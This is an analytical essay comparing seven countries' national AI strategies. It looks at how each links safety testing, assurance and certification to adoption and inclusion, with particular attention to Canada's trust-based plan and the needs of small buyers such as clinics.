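A health ministry can bar a chatbot from handling prescriptions until Tigrinya speakers have tested it, but someone still has to organise and pay for the test. Governments have begun to plan for such tests in their national AI strategies. The seven governments compared here all want more people to use AI, and each has a body that tests AI or studies its risks. They differ more on what to test, and on whether groups at risk of being left out influence the tests or only get help accessing AI.

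The table covers Canada's *AI for All* (June 2026), Britain's roadmap for third-party assurance (September 2025), America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) and White House Accord (September 2026), India's AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025), Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025), Kenya's AI strategy for 2025–2030 and Australia's National AI Plan (December 2025), along with related measures.

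| Country | How safety relates to adoption | Who tests, and with what money | What they test | Who gets help with access | Does inclusion shape the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Safety builds the trust that adoption needs | Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a further C$50 million | AI models; the government also plans to certify products | Students, small firms, researchers | For French in government; otherwise little so far |
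| Britain | Independent assurance builds confidence and is an industry in its own right | AI Security Institute and private firms; £11 million for new methods | Frontier risks, and whatever clients pay firms to check | Businesses that lack AI skills | Slightly, through a more diverse assurance workforce |
| United States | Adoption comes first, and evaluation makes AI reliable enough to use | The federal institute, and auditors that AI companies hire | National security risks and company safety practices | Workers, researchers, allies that buy American AI | No |
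| India | Trust is the foundation, but innovation comes before restraint | A safety institute spread across universities; ₹20.46 crore for "safe and trusted AI" | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | Start-ups and researchers who need computing power | Partly, through risks specific to India |
| Singapore | Testing gives firms the confidence to deploy AI | Specialist firms and a university-based institute | Applications in real use | Small firms, through grants | Yes, through regional languages and cultures |
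| Kenya | Good governance supports a home-grown AI industry | Kenya's institute, mostly through joint tests | Answers in Swahili, and local kinds of fraud | Local developers and researchers | Yes, in the joint tests |
| Australia | Existing laws and a new institute protect people as AI spreads | AI Safety Institute, A$29.9 million | Advanced models and new risks | Small firms, remote areas, First Nations | Mostly no; inclusion concerns the benefits |

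### Canada's bet on trust

The Government of Canada calls trust the "north star" of its strategy. It reasons that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. It describes safety as the most basic form of trust and "not a brake on innovation". It wants to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

Business use of AI was already rising quickly before the strategy could have had any effect. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a consultation paper from the federal innovation department (ISED), reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of businesses had used AI in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% a year earlier. Nearly all of those 12 months came before the government published the strategy on 4 June. If the share kept rising by seven percentage points a year, it would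 pass 60% in 2032, two years ahead of the target. Growth may well slow, because many of the remaining firms see no use for AI. But even if Canada reaches 60% on time, that will be weak evidence that the government's trust measures worked.

The wording of the target adds to this problem. The 12% refers to firms that used AI to produce goods or services, while the 60% target covers firms that have "adopted AI tools". When the US Census Bureau switched to a broader question, measured AI use nearly doubled. If Canada did the same, it could get much closer to its target even if no firm changed how it used AI.

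Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, puts the strategy's total spending at C$2.3 billion. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, about 2% of that, and subsidised computing power gets 14 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because computers cost more than researchers and a law can protect people without a large budget. The law firm BLG (2026) notes that Canada is addressing AI's risks through several existing areas of law, such as privacy and online safety, instead of a single AI statute.

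Two of the new laws, against sexual deepfakes and false election information made with AI, had passed by July, but a privacy bill and an online safety bill that covers chatbots had not. Nichols (2026) reported in *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* that November's federal budget set aside C$176 million over five years for a commission on digital safety and data protection. That is more than three times the new money for the safety institute. A regulator can punish a company after its chatbot harms a child, which may make other companies more careful, but this would not help the nurse in the rural clinic decide which diagnostic tool to buy.

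### Who tests for the small buyer?

Abaniwonda (2026), in *AI for All Needs Assurance for All*, makes this criticism in detail. Leke Abaniwonda, who runs Wonda Designs, imagines a procurement officer in Saskatoon who must decide whether an AI system is safe, fair and reliable enough to use next quarter. Laws define what is forbidden and international partnerships produce shared principles, but neither shows whether this particular system is good enough.

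Abaniwonda argues that Canada has research and rules but nothing in between that a buyer can use. The safety institute funds research. From May 2027, the federal financial regulator will require the institutions it supervises to manage the risks of the models they use, including those they buy, but each will have to do so on its own. A large bank can hire a team for this, but a clinic or small manufacturer cannot, so it must either take the seller's word or go without. Since many of the sellers are foreign, Abaniwonda also considers this a failure of sovereignty, one of the strategy's three central values.

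The government has promised that the institute will also conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models", so part of this criticism is too harsh. But the officer would not learn much from a model evaluation about a product built on that model, because the product may have different safeguards and connect to the buyer's own records.

The prediction that adoption will stall without shared assurance is also doubtful, because adoption rose by more than half in a year while small firms had no such service. Abaniwonda's argument is stronger for clinics and other buyers whose mistakes could badly hurt someone, and strongest when it is about which systems they choose.

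#### A shared assurance service

Abaniwonda wants to treat assurance as public infrastructure. The National Research Council maintains Canada's measurement standards, so no hospital has to work out for itself how much a kilogram weighs. In the same way, a shared service could connect the council, the safety institute, the three national AI research institutes and the Standards Council of Canada. It would offer three levels of assurance:

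- shared evaluations, benchmarks and red teaming for most systems;
- formal assessment against standards for systems where more is at stake;
- mathematical verification for the most critical uses, such as clinical decisions and the control of infrastructure.

The comparison with the kilogram partly holds, because a national laboratory could maintain reference tests and use them to check whether private testers get the right answers. But unlike a kilogram, a diagnostic tool may work well in Saskatoon and badly in Halifax, and it may change with the next update.

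The third level has a more basic difficulty, because a mathematical proof requires a precise statement of what the system must do. The makers of the robo-advisor in the German experiment could express a customer's risk preferences as a formula, but nobody can write a formula for good medical advice. A proof might guarantee that a tool never recommends more than a drug's maximum dose, which would be valuable, but the tool could still recommend the wrong drug. Clinics would therefore still need the ordinary tests that Abaniwonda assigns to the lower levels.

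#### Would certification be enough?

The strategy's most direct answer to the objection is the Canada Trusted AI Certification program, which is meant to help people identify trustworthy products. Abaniwonda does not mention it. If the program works, it would meet much of the objection, because the officer in Saskatoon could check for a certificate for free and without technical knowledge.

The size depends on decisions that the government had not announced by July, when ISED was still developing the programme. One is what the certificate would cover. Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, is working on accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company can manage its work carefully and still sell a tool that misses strokes, so a Canadian certificate based only on management would leave the officer's question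 unanswered.

Canada would also have to decide who chooses and pays the testers. If developers do, the programme could repeat the problems of Gujarat's audits and TRUSTe's seals. If the programme publishes only the products that pass, buyers will not know whether an uncertified product failed or never applied. This would hurt small developers most, since they are the least able to pay for a test. ISED recognises a similar risk with labels for AI-generated content, which can lead people to assume that anything without a label is authentic.

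Even under a well-run certification scheme, buyers would need to check products locally. Suppose a central test of a product costs 40,000, and checking it with one clinic's patients, languages and equipment costs 500. A clinic that did both alone would pay 40,500. If certification let 200 clinics split the cost of the central test, each would pay 700, including 500 for the local check. Someone would still have to visit each clinic to do that check. A shared service like the one Abaniwonda proposes could send a tester, so it could complement certification.

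The government's example of successful AI in hospitals shows the value of local evidence. CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff when a patient's condition is likely to worsen suddenly. Researchers found that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital began using it. Another hospital with fewer nurses might get the same warnings but be unable to respond in time, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

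Medical buyers may get more specific help from a standard for clinical AI than from a general certificate. According to DGSI's *New National Standard Proposed to Improve Transparency and Accountability for AI* (2026), a Canadian standards body opened a draft on AI in clinical care to public comment from August to October. The draft includes continued monitoring of a system's performance, which would catch some problems that appear after an update. The certification programme could use such standards for each field instead of creating one test for all fields.

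The government has made other promises that depend on testing. In the launch announcement, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents". The strategy also includes a shared library of open-source tools that are supposed to be secure. Officials will have to decide which agents are trusted and which tools are secure, whether or not the certificate is finished. If they published the tests behind those decisions, small buyers could use the tests too.

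### French, Indigenous languages and accessibility

Canada promises that AI systems used by the federal government will "perform equally well in both official languages". This commitment to inclusion directly determines what officials must test, because a department cannot know whether it has kept the promise unless it tests in French as well as English.

The department also needs to decide how large a gap between the languages it will accept. Suppose a tool gives wrong answers to 5% of questions in both languages. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that French is no more than two percentage points worse, the department would need about 1,470 questions in each language. Allowing a gap of five points would reduce that to about 235. But a five-point gap would mean that French speakers got twice as many wrong answers, which few people would call equal.

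The rule could slow adoption when a tool is ready in English first. A department would have to hold the tool back, improve the French version or break the promise. The delay may be worthwhile, because French speakers would otherwise get a worse service from their government. Developers who want federal contracts would also have a reason to improve how well their products work in French, and a hospital in Québec that bought the same product would benefit.

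No such guarantee covers Indigenous languages. About 40,000 people speak Inuktitut, for example, and a federal chatbot could meet the official-language rule while giving them dangerous answers. The strategy instead promises support for Indigenous-led projects, including work on language technology at the National Research Council and Mila, one of the three AI institutes. It also promises Indigenous peoples control over how AI is built and used in their communities.

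That control matters for testing because a test in Inuktitut requires text or recordings that a community may not want to give a developer. An Indigenous organisation could write the questions, keep them private and report only the results. This would respect the community's wishes and make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. But the strategy sets aside no separate amount for testing, so its funding for Indigenous-led work would have to cover both testing and new tools.

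Accessibility is closer to becoming something AI products are tested for. In 2025 Canada published what it calls the world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI. The government plans to promote the standard, but promotion alone leaves developers to choose whether to follow it. If certification required the standard, a product that a blind person could not use would fail, however accurate its answers were. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Building Trust through Governance* similarly recommends making UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment a condition of certification, partly so that affected communities have a say. Without any such requirement, a product could be called trustworthy even if it served only most customers well. Each extra requirement would raise costs for small developers, so the government might need to help pay for it.

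### Britain trains the testers first

In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), ministers argue, like their Canadian counterparts, that assurance builds confidence and so supports adoption. Canada plans to certify AI products, but the UK is starting with the people who test them and has left product certification outside the roadmap's scope.

The government had good reasons for caution. Officials found that the quality of assurance services was unclear and that technical standards were still developing. They cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could cause harm. Testers often could not get the information they needed, because clients worried about commercial secrets or did not know what to share.

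Officials considered three ways to improve quality: certifying the people who do the testing, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. They chose to start with the people. Certifying methods could give the false impression that experts agree on the best ones, and would make it harder to adopt better ones later. It could also be slow. Under a long-established scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

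The government has since set up a consortium to build the new profession. BCS, a professional body for computing, says the consortium's tasks are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of the information that testers need. Computer Weekly reports that BCS leads the consortium and that the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. The trade association techUK runs the consortium's industry advisory group, and says the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are responsible for work on measurement.

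Better training would help with honest mistakes, but neither training nor a voluntary code of ethics would remove the commercial pressure that corrupted Gujarat's certified auditors. The consortium could do more by proposing rules on who appoints a tester and when the results must be public.

British ministers also want assurance to become a large industry. They estimate that it was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year. This goal can conflict with the interests of people who buy AI. Shared testing is the most useful reform for small buyers such as clinics because it saves them money, but it could also shrink the assurance industry. A government that measured success by the industry's revenue might resist that reform.

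The UK's fund for new assurance methods is much smaller than its fund for business skills. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund (2026)*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes an £11 million programme for new ways to assure AI. The roadmap directs this money at risks from highly capable systems, although the government may also use it to test assurance alongside new AI in its adoption centres. For access and adoption, Computer Weekly reports a separate £200 million fund to improve skills in businesses, about 18 times as much. Some of that money could also improve safety, because firms with better-trained staff may ask sellers harder questions.

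The roadmap addresses inclusion mainly through the workforce. Ministers want testers from more varied backgrounds because these testers may notice assumptions that others miss. This could shape the tests, as it did when experts from nine Asian countries gave Singapore different lists of biases. But the effect depends on who is hired, and a diverse team paid to check a system's security may never look for bias.

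Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called for an international agreement on 30 November 2026. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will seek support for it while chairing the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. India, Brazil and South Africa are members, so some large developing countries would help write the text, but most poorer countries would take part only if Britain invited them. The independent checks would be the most useful part for small countries if governments agreed to share the results.

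### The United States backs evaluation too

The Trump administration puts adoption and competition first, but it still supports testing. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House blamed slow adoption in fields such as health care partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, a diagnosis close to Canada's. The plan's remedies include regulatory sandboxes, guidance to help federal agencies evaluate their own systems, and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

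The plan defines the harms more narrowly than Canada does. It directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk. It also directed agencies to buy only language models that are free from "top-down ideological bias". This is a kind of fairness requirement, but it concerns the political slant of a model's answers and would not protect an older applicant rejected by hiring software. The plan addresses inclusion mostly by widening access, through training for workers, computing power for researchers and start-ups, and support for open-weight models.

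The White House Accord of September 2026 added commitments from companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start work before they know what standard to apply.

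The accord is voluntary, and each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reforms. It could still help if the auditors see evidence that companies now keep private and can publish what they find. It offers little direct help to a small hospital choosing software, because an audit of a company's controls does not compare products.

The American approach supports the claim that a government can want faster adoption and still see a need for evaluation. It is weaker evidence that safety and adoption always go together, because the administration mainly chose tests that protect national security or help AI spread.

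### Singapore, India, Kenya and Australia

Singapore has come closest to what the officer in Saskatoon needs. In 2025, its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations included Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered. The testers examined whole applications. They found that the right test depended heavily on how the application was used, and that realistic test data was often missing. They also had to check the steps inside an application, because the final answer could be correct even when an earlier step was wrong.

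These lessons suggest that a single certificate for all AI products would be hard to design. The pilot does not show that testing increased adoption, because the participants had already decided to use AI. Most were also larger than a rural clinic. Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025. It could learn more by including small firms that have not yet chosen a product.

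India's guidelines begin with the principle that trust is the foundation of AI, but they also favour "innovation over restraint", and the government decided not to write a general AI law for now. Its spending strongly favours access. The original 2024 budget for its national AI programme allocated ₹4,563 crore (a crore is ten million) to computing power and ₹20.46 crore to "safe and trusted AI". The safety allocation was about 0.2% of the total budget, a tenth of the share that Canada gave its safety institute. Start-ups and researchers benefit from being able to rent advanced chips at a subsidised price, since few in India could otherwise afford them.

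Gaikwad's two-hour experiment on an ordinary computer showed that a small budget can pay for useful tests. India's safety institute saves money by working through universities instead of building one large laboratory. The guidelines also call for a risk classification that reflects harms in India and a national database of AI incidents. If officials included caste in the classification and accepted incident reports in Indian languages, inclusion would shape what the institute tests. Otherwise, a programme that spreads AI quickly to hundreds of millions of people would depend on tests that other countries designed for their own populations.

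Kenya's strategy, published in March 2025, aims to make the country a leader in developing AI models in Africa, using local data and talent. It treats good governance, ethics and inclusion as conditions for reaching that goal. Kenya's work on the joint international tests is stronger evidence of its influence than the strategy is, although public records show no computing power dedicated to repeating those tests.

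In 2024 Australia's government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan relies instead on existing laws and a new safety institute with A$29.9 million in funding. The plan's three goals are to capture the opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Inclusion falls mostly under the second goal, through help for small firms, remote areas and First Nations people. Separating inclusion from safety makes it easy for one department to promote AI in remote communities while another tests it only in standard English. Canada is already working with Australia's institute on evaluation, and the two countries could start by testing AI for Indigenous languages, a problem they share.

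### Promised, funded and delivered

Governments tend to announce these measures in the same way whether they already exist or are only intended. The table lists a measure as delivered if people can use it, even if nobody has yet shown that it works.

| Measure | Money | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: subsidised computing power | C$1 billion | Delivered; firms have received awards |
| Canada: regional fund for AI adoption | C$500 million | Delivered; available since October 2026 |
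| Canada: AI literacy courses | C$13 million | Delivered; launched in September 2026 |
| Canada: larger safety institute | C$50 million | Funded; the institute itself has existed since 2024 |
| Canada: digital safety and data commission | C$176 million over five years | Funded in November 2026 |
| Canada: Trusted AI Certification | No separate amount in the strategy | Promised; in development in July 2026 |
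| Canada: equal performance in French | No separate amount in the strategy | Promised |
| Britain: assurance consortium | No separate amount in the roadmap | Delivered, but its professional standards are still to come |
| Britain: Manchester Compact | None | Proposed |
| United States: outside auditors under the accord | The companies pay | Promised for 31 December 2026 |
| Singapore: assurance pilot | Not compared here | Delivered in 2025 |

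In Canada, help with access to AI came before help with choosing it. *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, 2026) announced the regional fund on 13 October. The literacy programme had grown by the time it launched. The strategy had aimed to train more than 3,000 schoolteachers, but Friesen (2026), in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*, reported a target of more than 50,000, along with up to a million students. If the courses reach all of them, the government will spend about C$12 per person. That can pay for a good online course but not much teaching, and the people who most need help may be the least likely to finish it.

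The November budget again emphasised building and buying. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) reports support for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity and some money for AI governance. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, found that the largest new digital item was C$1 billion for government technology projects. Another C$21.8 million will pay for a fellowship programme to bring experts into government. These experts could help departments judge the AI they buy, but the officer in Saskatoon would benefit only if the experts shared their findings.

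Canada already uses subsidies to influence what firms buy. Nichols (2026) reported on 26 November, in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*, that the government will pay 80% of a firm's computing costs if it uses a "sovereign" provider. The government could encourage testing in the same way, by paying a larger share of the price when a small firm buys an independently tested product. Developers would then have a reason to get their products tested even before customers learned to look for a certificate.

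Canada could also use the regional fund to run the missing experiment on real purchases, by giving independent safety results to randomly chosen applicants. But firms that apply already want AI, so to learn whether assurance brings in new users, officials would have to make the same offer to firms that have not applied.
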